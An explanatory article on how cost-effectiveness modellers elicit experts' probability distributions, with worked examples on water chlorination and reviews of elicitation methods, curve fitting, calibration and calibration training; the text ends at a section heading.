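# Expert elicitation for cost-effectiveness models: how experts' estimates are collected, combined and checked

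## Why cost-effectiveness models need experts' estimates

Expert elicitation is a way to estimate quantities from experts' knowledge when estimates aren't available from studies. An analyst asks people who know a field about a quantity, such as the share of patients who will be alive ten years after a treatment, and records both what they expect and how unsure they are. Weather forecasters, engineers and food safety assessors use it, and so do people who build cost-effectiveness models. Health services and charitable funders use these models to compare what a programme costs with the good it does.

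### What a cost-effectiveness model does

A cost-effectiveness model is a set of equations, often in a spreadsheet, that estimates how much more a programme costs and achieves than an alternative, then divides the extra cost by the extra benefit. The alternative may be doing nothing new. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the example of screening 10,000 women at high risk of chlamydia compared with not screening them. Testing and treatment cost $23,844 and prevent 10.6 cases of pelvic inflammatory disease, a complication of chlamydia. Treating those cases would have cost $13,033, so the net cost of screening is $10,811, or about $1,020 for each case averted.

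The numbers that go into such a calculation are the model's inputs, and most models need a longer chain of them. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants in global health, modelled a programme to chlorinate water supplies run by a company called Uduma in three West African countries. In Mali, the programme would cost $7.80 a year for each child under five in the area. It would raise the share of those children who drink treated water by 49 percentage points, so each additional child reached would cost about $16 a year. About 2.1% of under-fives die each year, and GiveWell assumed that treated water would prevent 18% of those deaths. With these inputs, the estimated cost is about $4,100 per death averted.

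The 18% started as an estimate of 24% from randomised trials. GiveWell then used its judgment to reduce it by a quarter, because of doubts about the trials themselves, and by a further 2%, because the causes of child deaths in Mali differ from those where the trials took place.

Deaths averted are a poor measure for a treatment that mainly relieves pain or disability, so health agencies tend to use a broader unit. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). To count QALYs, an analyst multiplies the time a patient spends in each state of health by a score for the quality of life in that state. In the 2026 edition of its evaluation manual, NICE defines the cost-effectiveness ratio as expected additional cost divided by expected additional QALYs, and asks for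 results that value a QALY at £25,000 and at £35,000.

### Where the data run out

A cost-effectiveness model needs a value for every input. If nobody knows whether a drug still works in year ten, the analyst has to enter a number that assumes it does, does not, or works partly.

Short trials often create this problem. When a treatment affects survival, NICE wants costs and benefits counted over the patient's whole life, which usually means extending the results well past the end of the trial. Its manual suggests running separate scenarios in which the effect stops, fades or lasts, but the trial data alone can't show which scenario is right. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with cancer drugs, which a regulator may license because they delay tumour growth, before anyone has shown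 that patients live longer.

For rare diseases there may be too few patients for a trial of useful size. New devices and diagnostic tests often reach the market with limited evidence, and tests are harder to evaluate because their benefit comes from the treatment that follows. Sometimes good evidence exists but comes from a different population, and somebody has to judge how far the results carry over.

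Even several trials may leave a model's input uncertain, as with the effect of water chlorination on child mortality. Deaths are rare enough that a trial needs a very large number of children to detect a change, and no single chlorination trial has been large enough. GiveWell's *Chlorine Vouchers* (2023), an assessment of programmes that give families coupons for free chlorine, bases its estimate on the pooled results of five trials. The pooled result was a 12% fall in deaths among under-fives, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the trial data) from a 31% fall to a 13% rise.

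For chlorine vouchers, GiveWell relied on two trials, one in Malawi and one in Kenya, and neither measured deaths. In Malawi, the researchers paid shopkeepers a monthly stipend to take part, and no shop ran out of chlorine. GiveWell expects that shops in a large programme would run out, and that fewer families would then use their vouchers. It had to guess how many fewer, because it had not seen a voucher programme running at scale when it wrote its *Chlorine Vouchers Scoping Grant* in October 2024.

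Research grants are the extreme case, because a study's findings can't be measured before it is done. GiveWell's *In-Line Chlorination Research* reports that the organisation recommended $2.1 million in May 2025 for work in Nigeria and India, including a small trial, partly to learn whether a larger trial would be feasible. The value of such a grant depends on how likely the results are to change later decisions and how much better those decisions would be. Drug developers and public research funders face the same problem when they model the value of a clinical trial before it starts.

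In *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) found 21 cost-effectiveness studies that had used formal elicitation, mainly where data on some input were scarce or absent. Eight concerned diagnosis or screening. Four assessed technologies at such an early stage that doctors might have had no direct experience of them.

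### Informal opinion and structured elicitation

Analysts fill these gaps with expert judgment whether or not they have a formal method for it. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a review by van Hest and colleagues of 25 company submissions to NICE from late 2018 and early 2019. Experts contributed to 23 of them and informed 173 inputs, through advisory boards, surveys and ad hoc conversations. Only four gave specific detail on how the companies had consulted the experts. The report also summarises a review by Cadham and colleagues of health models up to June 2021, which found 40 uses of structured elicitation and 112 of informal or unclear methods.

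An informal expert opinion can be no more than agreement that an estimate is plausible, which is useful to know but hard to put into a model. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* estimates that two kinds of chlorination programme reduce under-five deaths by about 6% to 11%, and notes that the experts GiveWell spoke with found this plausible. A specialist who privately expected 4% and another who expected 15% might both have called the range plausible.

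Structured expert elicitation is a planned, documented procedure for getting experts to state their uncertainty about an unknown number, called the target quantity, as a probability distribution. Soares, Colson and colleagues call elicitation structured only if the analysts write a protocol beforehand and follow it. A protocol lets outsiders see where an estimate came from, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. NICE's manual distinguishes elicitation from the opinions of clinicians and patients, which may support or contradict the data. Elicitation produces evidence for use where trials, other studies and registries provide none, or where the committee thinks it appropriate. NICE prefers structured methods because they are meant to limit bias and give some indication of the uncertainty, but it warns that the results are still open to bias and highly uncertain.

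In April 2025, GiveWell recommended $200,808 for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, to ask specialists and others how much a water chlorination programme in Nigeria would reduce deaths among children under five in a hypothetical randomised trial. In *Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect of Water Chlorination*, GiveWell explains that it had found it difficult to get experts to put numbers on their beliefs. The forecasts it had collected sometimes came without a proper explanation, so it could not tell how much weight to give them. It hoped a structured process would show how far the experts disagreed and over what.

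The wording of the target quantity also needed care, because two experts with the same beliefs could give different answers if they had different groups of children in mind. The fall in deaths is smaller among all children offered treated water than among those who actually drink it. Britt, Barker and colleagues (2025) listed the survey as *Water Quality Intervention Forecasting* on a public platform for research predictions, and it closed on 10 February 2026.

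### Estimates of fact and estimates of value

A large enough trial could measure how many deaths chlorine prevents and show which experts had come closest. Deciding how much it matters to prevent a child's death, compared with doubling a poor family's income, requires a value judgment, which can't be tested in a trial.

Cost-effectiveness models need both factual estimates and value judgments. GiveWell's chlorination model assigns 114 units of value to averting the death of a child under five in Mali, so that clean water can be compared with cash transfers. An epidemiologist has special knowledge of the death rate but no special authority on how much value to assign to averting a death. NICE's rules separate facts from values. Patients or their carers describe the state of health, and a representative sample of the UK public supplies the values that turn those descriptions into QALYs. Soares,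 Sharples and colleagues likewise left studies of people's preferences out of their review.

### Why a single best guess is not enough

In an invented example used below, a water treatment programme costs $1.50 per child per year, and without it 10 in every 1,000 children die each year. The cost is realistic, because GiveWell put the cost of chlorine dispensers at $1.22 to $1.87 per person served in the footnotes to *A major update in our assessment of water quality interventions*. Everything else in the example, including the experts, is made up.

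For 1,000 children the programme costs $1,500 a year. If it reduces deaths by 10%, then 9 children die instead of 10, and the cost per death averted is $1,500. In general,

cost per death averted = cost per child ÷ (death rate × reduction in deaths)

which here is $1.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.10) = $1,500. The analyst knows the cost and the death rate. The target quantity is the percentage reduction in deaths, and three experts give their views on it.

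| Expert | 5% quantile | 50% quantile (median) | 95% quantile | Cost per death averted at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 12% | $2,500 |
| B | 4% | 10% | 20% | $1,500 |
| C | 8% | 18% | 35% | about $830 |

Each row summarises a probability distribution, which describes how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Expert B's 5% quantile is 4%, so B thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the programme cuts deaths by less than 4%. The 50% quantile is the median. B's median is 10%, so B thinks the reduction is as likely to be above 10% as below it. The 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so B is 90% sure that the reduction is between 4% and 20%.

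Suppose the analyst had asked B only for a best guess, and B had said 10%. A funder willing to pay up to $2,000 per death averted needs a reduction of at least 7.5%, so the programme would qualify. But the funder wouldn't know how likely that conclusion was to be wrong. B's interval extends down to 4%, where each death averted costs $3,750, while another expert might give the same best guess and be nearly certain of it. Bojke and colleagues warn that an analysis that omits such uncertainty can mislead decision makers about the consequences of their choice. It also leaves them unable to judge whether more research, such as a new trial, would be worth its cost, because that depends on how likely the current best guess is to be wrong, and by how much.

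"Best guess" is ambiguous as well. Some people will give their median and others the single value they think most likely, but a model usually needs the mean, which is the average of all the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If a reduction of 5%, 10% or 30% is equally likely, the median is 10% but the mean is 15%. A funder who backed many programmes like that would avert an average of 1.5 deaths per 1,000 children, 50% more than they would expect from the median. The mean and median differ when the possible values extend further in one direction than in the other. Expert C's 95% quantile is 17 points above the median and the 5% quantile only 10 points below it, so C's mean is probably somewhat higher than the median of 18%. Its exact value depends on the shape of the curve that the analyst draws through the three points.

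For these reasons, NICE asks modellers to give each uncertain input a distribution and, in most cases, to base the main result on a probabilistic analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn from their distributions. Its manual lists formal elicitation as one way to obtain a distribution when data are lacking.

The invented experts also disagree by more than their medians alone show. A thinks there is only a 5% chance that the programme cuts deaths by more than 12%, while C thinks there is a 50% chance that it cuts them by more than 18%. Averaging the three medians would give a little over 11%, which is close to B's view but doesn't show how far apart A and C are.

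## Turning an expert's belief into a probability distribution

To get numbers like expert B's, an analyst chooses the experts, defines the target quantity, summarises the existing evidence and asks the questions. The analyst then fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows it to the expert, who can revise the answers if the curve looks wrong.

### Choosing the experts

Most experts in health elicitations are clinicians, who know the disease but may never have put a probability on a belief. In *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) advise analysts to recruit people for their knowledge of the subject and teach them about probability in a training session. They suggest at least five experts with a range of views, and ask analysts to minimise and record conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone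 with a stake in the result could remove the people who know the treatment best.

The 21 cost-effectiveness studies that Soares, Sharples and colleagues reviewed each used between 2 and 23 experts. Analysts typically recruited their own collaborators or people their colleagues recommended. This is convenient, but a small circle of experts may share the same unrepresentative experience.

### Questions that experts can answer

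Experts find a question easier to answer if it is about something they could in principle count. A doctor sees how many patients die within a year, but never sees a hazard rate or a regression coefficient. The question also has to state the population, the period and the conditions.

In *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures*, Dalal, Bromiley and colleagues (2022) asked experts how often radiologists report a spinal fracture that shows up on a CT scan taken for another reason. The experts had to imagine 100 patients with such a fracture, all 70-year-olds whom the National Health Service had referred for a scan, and say how many would have it correctly reported. If the question had been how good radiologists are at spotting fractures, one expert might have pictured a spine specialist and another a radiologist at a busy general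 hospital.

Expert B's target quantity, the percentage reduction in deaths, is a ratio, and the York protocol advises against asking for ratios directly. A better question would be: "Think of 10,000 children under five in this district, of whom 100 would die in the next year without the programme. If the programme offered all their families treated water for that year, how many would die?" B could answer 90, with a 90% interval from 80 to 96. The analyst would convert those answers into a reduction of 10%, with an interval from 4% to 20%.

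Clinicians lose track of some patients, who move away, change doctors or die of something else. Bojke and colleagues therefore expect experts to find median survival easier to judge than mean survival, which depends on the few patients who live longest. They also suggest asking about shorter periods, although the analyst must then extrapolate further. Testing the questions on a few experts first can show whether they understand the wording as intended.

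### Breaking a quantity into simpler ones

A relative risk is the risk of an event with treatment divided by the risk without it. To elicit one, an analyst can first ask an expert how many of 100 untreated patients would relapse. If the expert's best estimate is 20, the analyst then asks, "If 20 is correct, how many of the 100 would relapse with the treatment?" An answer of 14 gives a relative risk of 14/20, or 0.7.

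The word "suppose" matters because an expert who is unsure whether 10 or 30 untreated patients would relapse is unsure about treated patients for the same reason. If the analyst asked about the two groups separately and drew values for each independently, some draws would pair 10 untreated relapses with 20 treated ones. The model would then include a chance that treatment does harm, which the expert never believed.

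Rates over time can come from a simple proportion. If a share π of patients die within t years, and the risk of death is constant, the yearly rate is

λ = −ln(1 − π) ÷ t

and the share still alive after any number of years T is e^(−λT). An expert who thinks that 40% of patients will die within two years implies a rate of −ln(0.6) ÷ 2, or about 0.26 a year, and five-year survival of about 28%.

The risk may not be constant, so the analyst can ask a second question about the survivors: "Of the patients alive at two years, how many in 100 will die in the next three?" If the expert says 30, five-year survival is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If the analyst instead asked separately about survival at two years and at five, some random draws could have more people alive at five years than at two. Bojke and colleagues describe a study of severe pressure ulcers in which experts estimated the share of wounds that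 would heal within six months, then the share of the remaining wounds that would heal in the following six.

The same technique works when patients can end up in one of several states. If an expert separately estimates the shares who will be stable, worse or dead, with uncertainty around each, the three may not add up to 100%. The analyst can instead ask what share will die, then what share of the survivors will be worse, and calculate the stable share by subtraction.

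Sometimes existing data supply part of the answer. The pressure ulcer study had data on how many wounds healed but not on how many patients had surgery to close them. Its analysts asked what share of healed patients had had surgery and what share of surgical patients healed, then applied Bayes' theorem:

P(surgery) = P(surgery, given healed) × P(healed) ÷ P(healed, given surgery)

As a hypothetical example, if half of all patients heal, 20% of those who heal had surgery, and 80% of surgical patients heal, then 12.5% of all patients have surgery (0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8).

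### Quantities that move together

Some quantities remain correlated even after the analyst has simplified the questions. Suppose a model needs the programme's effect on diarrhoea as well as on deaths. If expert B is too pessimistic about one, B is probably too pessimistic about the other. A probabilistic analysis that samples the two effects independently would combine a large effect on diarrhoea with a small effect on deaths more often than B would expect.

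The analyst can elicit this dependence by asking how new information would change the expert's estimate: "You expected the programme to cut diarrhoea by 25%. If a trial showed it was really 40%, what would your median for deaths be?" If B still says 10%, the analyst can treat the two effects as independent, but if B says 14%, the analyst builds that shift into the model.

Another way to elicit the correlation between two effects is to ask the expert for the probability that both will exceed the medians the expert gave. This probability is 25% (a half times a half) if the effects are independent and 50% if they always rise and fall together. An answer of 35% would imply a correlation of about 0.59 if the two effects follow a joint normal distribution. Bojke and colleagues report that Chaloner and others used this question for two treatments that shared a comparator.

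Few analysts ask experts how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Seven of the 21 studies that Soares, Sharples and colleagues reviewed raised the problem of dependence. Three of these did nothing about it, two redefined their quantities so they could treat them as independent, and two asked experts about the dependence.

### Summarising the evidence

Analysts often give experts a summary of the existing studies before asking the questions, so that nobody answers without knowing about an important trial. Griffiths, Dunning and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases*, advise drug developers to make this summary full and objective.

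Some researchers worry that experts who see a summary of published results will treat it as the correct answer. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials and found disagreement on this point. One team told its experts that their beliefs might differ from the published results for many good reasons. Dalal and colleagues avoided the problem by not mentioning published values.

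An expert who has read the pooled chlorination trials in the summary will probably take them into account. An analyst who then combines the expert's distribution with the same trials counts that evidence twice.

### Asking by repeated halving

In the bisection method, the expert repeatedly divides a range into two parts that seem equally likely. The York protocol recommends asking for the lowest and highest plausible values first, because people who start with a central value tend to stay too close to it. With expert B, the questions might go like this:

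1. What are the lowest and highest plausible reductions in deaths? B says 1% and 30%.
2. Which value is the true reduction equally likely to be above or below? B says 10%, which is the median.
3. Suppose the truth is below 10%. Which value would split that lower range into two equally likely parts? B says 7%.
4. Suppose instead that it is above 10%. Which value would split the upper range? B says 14%.

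B has now divided the plausible values into four ranges, 1–7%, 7–10%, 10–14% and 14–30%, each with a probability of about 25%. The analyst can check these answers by offering B an imaginary bet on whether the true value lies inside or outside the range 7–14%. If B would rather bet on inside, B thinks that range has a probability above 50%, so 7% and 14% are too far apart.

An analyst can also ask directly for other quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles in the earlier table. In either case, the analyst sets the probabilities and the expert supplies the values.

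### Asking with counters

In the roulette method, also called "chips and bins" or the histogram method, the analyst divides the possible values into ranges, and the expert spreads counters across the ranges to show how likely each one is. With 20 counters, each stands for a probability of 5%. Expert B might place them as follows.

| Reduction in deaths | 0–5% | 5–10% | 10–15% | 15–20% | 20–25% | 25–30% |
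|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 10% | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

Half the counters lie below 10% and one lies above 20%, which matches B's median and 95% quantile. B can see the shape of the distribution while building it and can move a counter if it looks wrong. But B can't show a 1% chance of a reduction above 25%, because the smallest probability available is 5%. More counters would solve this but make the task slower.

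### Fitting a curve

A probabilistic analysis needs a probability for every possible value, so the analyst fits a curve to the expert's answers. The beta distribution is a common choice for a proportion between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and the curve narrows as α and β grow.

The table below compares a beta distribution with a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve) and a lognormal distribution (which has a long right tail). All three match B's 5% quantile of 4% and 95% quantile of 20%. B's median of 10% is used to check the fit.

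| Fitted curve | Median | Mean | Chance that the reduction is below 2% | Chance that it is above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Beta (α = 4.16, β = 34.2) | 10.1% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| Lognormal | 8.9% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 0.67% |

The beta distribution fits best. The others miss B's median by at least a percentage point, and the differences in the tails are much larger. A reduction above 30% is about four times as likely under the lognormal curve as under the beta, and about 60 times as likely as under the normal. The order reverses at the low end, where a reduction of 2% or less is about 20 times as likely under the normal curve as under the lognormal. A 2% reduction would mean a cost of $7,500 per death averted.

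The normal curve also implies a 0.7% chance that the programme increases deaths, while the other two curves rule this out. B gave no view on this, so the result depends on which curve the analyst chose. Bojke and colleagues describe an approach by Dallow and others that makes the expert's view explicit. The analyst first asks the expert how likely it is that a drug works at all, then how large the benefit would be if it does.

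Software often fits a curve by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the expert's answers. But three quantiles don't determine the tails, even if the curve fits them perfectly. Suppose the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly between B's quantiles, starting at zero. The mean reduction is 11.25% if the last 5% of probability runs from 20% to 30%, and 13% if it runs from 20% to 100%, although all three quantiles are the same. The expert's highest plausible value helps the analyst choose the upper limit.

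### Showing the curve to the expert

Few experts will know what α = 4.16 means, so the analyst shows them a graph of the distribution and explains in words some of what it implies. For example, the beta curve gives a 1% chance that the programme reduces deaths by more than 25%. If B thinks that is too low, B can change their answers or the analyst can try another curve. The York protocol includes this step partly because people may be better at judging a range than at producing one. It also has experts explain their reasoning, which helps the analyst notice when an expert has answered a different question from the one asked.

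A fitted curve can have features that nobody intended. Dalal and colleagues fitted a beta distribution with α = 0.74 and β = 2.93 to one expert's view of what proportion of spinal fractures radiologists report. The distribution's mean is about 20%, but values close to zero are the most likely because α is below 1 and β is above 1. An expert who had given a median and quartiles might well object to that shape.

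The expert's approval is the analyst's only evidence that the curve matches the expert's belief, because nobody can compare the two directly.

### Two methods compared in a real model

*A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016) tested whether how experts are asked for their estimates affects a model's result. It used an existing model comparing two drugs for advanced prostate cancer, degarelix and triptorelin. Triptorelin causes an initial surge in testosterone, which can lead to spinal cord compression. Experts estimated the share of patients with this complication who would become paraplegic. The original model had no data on this share and treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

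The researchers invited 27 urologists and oncologists. Fifteen did not reply, two declined and ten agreed, of whom the researchers interviewed seven. The median time from invitation to interview was 98 days, and interviews lasted 28 minutes on average. One of the seven could not complete the roulette method, complaining, "It can't be done with 20 crosses!", which left six experts.

Each expert answered the same questions using both methods, in random order. For the second, "hybrid" method, experts gave the lowest, highest and most likely values. A formula divided the range into four intervals, and the experts gave a probability for each.

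When the researchers weighted all six experts equally, the average share of patients who would become paraplegic was 10% with the roulette method and 14% with the hybrid. The roulette distribution was also slightly narrower. The paper describes one expert's mean as close to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with these averages because that expert alone should have contributed about 16 percentage points, more than either average.

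The choice of method made little difference to the model's result. Degarelix cost about £174,000 per QALY with the roulette answers and £163,000 with the hybrid answers, compared with about £134,000 in the original analysis. All three were far above the £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY that the health service was normally willing to pay. A model with a result closer to that limit would have been a harder test of whether the choice of method matters.

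Grigore and colleagues also report that elicitation reduced the uncertainty about which drug to choose. They measured this by the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the true values of the model's inputs before deciding. It fell by 74% to 86%, depending on the elicitation method and how the researchers weighted the experts. This fall doesn't show that the experts were right, because almost any opinion would be narrower than a range from 0% to 100%.

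The experts generally found the roulette method easier, but five of the seven preferred the hybrid method for a future exercise. One of them said that the hybrid method required more thought and might therefore be more accurate.

### Can people express how uncertain they are?

The doctors' preferences and the model's results do not show which method better captures what a person knows, so the York team tested this by controlling what participants knew. Bojke and colleagues had 72 students play a computer game in which they treated simulated patients. Most of the students were undergraduates, and all had a health background or were in clinical training. On each clinic day they chose one of two pills and saw how many of that day's patients recovered. They then estimated what share of all patients the better pill would help. The game was their only source of information, so the researchers could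 calculate the distribution that the evidence justified.

Each student played four games, one for each combination of method (bisection or roulette) and evidence (strong or weak). Strong evidence was 25 clinic days with a steady recovery rate, and weak evidence was 10 days with a rate that varied from day to day.

The students' distributions centred on roughly the right value, with an average error of about one percentage point, but their widths did not vary enough with the strength of the evidence. The typical distribution was about four times as wide as it should have been when the evidence was strong, and about half as wide as it should have been when the evidence was weak. With strong evidence, bisection produced wider distributions than the roulette method and so did slightly worse. With weak evidence, which the researchers consider more typical of health decisions, the two methods performed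 about equally.

Most students preferred the roulette method, by 47 to 23 with two indifferent, unlike the doctors in the prostate cancer study. The York protocol accepts both kinds of method. The results suggest that switching methods would do little to solve the larger problem, at least for people like these students.

A second experiment tested whether people can answer questions about a population they have not seen. The students watched patients from two subgroups, in a ratio such as 80 to 20, and then estimated the recovery rate in a population split equally between them. These estimates were about as accurate as their estimates for the population they had observed. This mildly supports asking doctors about patients unlike their own, but the students had seen both subgroups and only had to reweight them. The researchers warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference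 in accuracy.

### What analysts do in practice

In their 2018 review, Soares, Sharples and colleagues found no standard way of asking experts for a distribution. In ten of the 21 studies, experts assigned probabilities to given ranges of values, and in at least seven they gave values for stated probabilities. Researchers often based these choices on small pilots, whose results conflicted. Many called the roulette method intuitive, but in one pilot two of the three experts preferred to give 95% intervals. Another team found that dividing the range into six intervals produced very narrow distributions and that overlapping intervals confused people.

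Only five studies described how they trained their experts, and none reported whether experts had skipped individual questions. One team compared experts' comments with their numbers and found that one expert had written "I don't know, this isn't my area of research" next to extremely confident probabilities.

In 2024, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five published protocols, including the York protocol and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a group procedure that comes with free software. They suggest that asking for quantiles may suit experts with little training in probability less well. The York experiment gives only limited support for this advice. Its students found bisection, a quantile method, harder, but did about as well with it when the evidence was weak.

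Practice still varies despite the guidance. Griffiths and colleagues found 112 papers on expert judgment in rare diseases, of which only 2% used structured expert elicitation. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (2025) reports that companies and researchers often consult experts about survival but less often document a formal method. Many of the published studies started from SHELF but changed it considerably.

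Analysts also use the term "structured expert elicitation" loosely. Robert and Lakhanpal (2025), in *OP11 How Has Structured Expert Elicitation Been Used To Provide Evidence*, count 27 company submissions to NICE on rare diseases as using structured elicitation, but define it as a way to generate qualitative data. In *Cost-effectiveness of cancer interventions in Rwanda* (2026), 12 cancer experts worked in small groups to rate treatments by whether a patient would survive for less than six months, up to five years, or longer. The researchers also called this structured expert elicitation, but the ratings don't include how likely each group thought each outcome was, so a probabilistic analysis would still need a distribution from another source.

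## Calibration and whether training improves it

An analyst can record an expert's belief accurately and still put a misleading distribution into the model, because the expert may be far too confident. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 100 statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80 of them will be true. If they give 90% intervals for 100 quantities, about 90 of the intervals will contain the true value.

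One answer is weak evidence about calibration. If the true reduction in deaths were 3%, just below expert B's interval of 4% to 20%, B might still be well calibrated, since a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. Many answers can mislead too if the outcomes share a cause. Suppose an expert gives each of ten chlorination programmes a 70% chance of success, and the only doubt is whether chlorine works at all. Either all ten will succeed or all ten will fail, and the expert will look miscalibrated either way. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who get no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. They conclude that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

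### Calibration, resolution and closeness to the truth

A well-calibrated person can be wrong often. The *Calibration* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, compares someone who is 60% sure of each prediction and right 60% of the time with someone who is 99% sure and right 90% of the time. The second person is right more often but is less well calibrated. Similarly, an expert's medians may all be close to the truth while the intervals around them are too narrow to contain it.

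Resolution is how far forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, imagine a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days. Forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster with perfect resolution would say 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Interval estimates can also be well calibrated without being useful. An expert who gives nine absurdly wide ranges and one impossible one will have a hit rate of exactly 90%.

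### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. For a yes/no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Analysts average the scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

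To split the score into its parts, an analyst groups forecasts that have the same stated probability:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in the group that happened.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share in the group and the share overall.
- Base-rate uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the share of all the events that happened. It depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

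The averages in the first two give each group a weight equal to its share of the forecasts.

In an invented example, an expert forecasts whether 20 trials will succeed. The expert gives ten trials an 80% chance, and seven succeed. The expert gives the other ten a 20% chance, and three succeed. Half of the trials succeed, so the base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01 and resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. The table compares this with other forecasts for the same trials.

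| Forecasts for the two groups of trials | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every trial | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who is always certain and is right about 70% of the trials scores worse here than one who always says 50%. Training could teach the expert to say 70% instead of 80%, which would improve the score by 0.01. To improve it much further, the expert would need to know more about which trials will succeed. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a common hypothesis that training mainly helps calibration and knowledge of the field mainly helps resolution. Muehlhauser found little research on this, but what he found tended to support it.

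### Overconfidence and other biases

People are usually overconfident. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a moderately difficult question are typically right about 75% of the time. They tend to be even more overconfident when they give intervals. According to the summary of a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reprinted on the website Daily Speculations, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside intervals that should have missed only 2%.

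An overconfident expert makes a model's result look more certain than it is. Suppose expert B's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time. The normal curve fitted to B's answers gives an 18% chance that the programme reduces deaths by less than 7.5%, the minimum the funder requires. If the analyst widens the curve so that only half the probability lies between 4% and 20%, that chance rises to 35%. The mean reduction is still 12%, but the funder now has a stronger reason to pay for more research before deciding.

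Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and not move far enough from it. If the analyst mentions the 12% fall in deaths found in the pooled chlorination trials, experts may give answers near 12% even for a district where they have good reason to expect a smaller fall. This shifts the whole distribution, and several experts with the same anchor will appear to agree.

Motivated bias comes from having a stake in the answer. A doctor who helped develop a treatment may overstate its benefit, which makes the treatment look more cost-effective. Motives can also make an expert's distribution too wide. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, note that intelligence analysts may hedge to avoid blame. They cite earlier research that found more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts were underconfident on the whole. In a cost-effectiveness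 model, underconfidence would exaggerate the value of further research.

Bojke and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce bias and found consistent support for giving experts feedback and avoiding unnecessary anchors. The evidence on bias warnings and training was conflicting.

### A calibration training session

Kelly and Mandel studied an online course from Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy. It takes three to four hours and works roughly as follows:

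1. Participants judge ten true/false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They also give 90% intervals for ten quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth.
2. They see the correct answers and their hit rate. If only five of the ten intervals contain the true value, the hit rate is 50% and the intervals are too narrow.
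3. They learn to check each end of an interval with an imaginary bet. Would they rather win $1,000 if Shakespeare was born after their earliest year, or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability of 95%? If they prefer the wheel, they should choose an earlier year.
4. They practise starting with extremely wide intervals and narrowing them. They also imagine that their answer has turned out to be wrong and explain why.
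5. They take five more tests, the last four with 20 questions of each type, and adjust their confidence or their intervals after each one.

A single test measures calibration only roughly. On a test with twenty 90% intervals, a perfectly calibrated person will capture 17 to 19 true values about three-quarters of the time. But someone whose intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time will also capture 17 or more in about 41% of tests.

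Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), attended a shorter version of this training as a webinar. Two other participants were grossly overconfident at first but perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions. Open Philanthropy, whose decisions depended on judgments such as a 20% chance that a campaign would succeed, commissioned its own calibration training app for its staff and the public. Users assign probabilities to factual statements, see which are true and track their results over hundreds of questions.

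### Trials with general-knowledge questions

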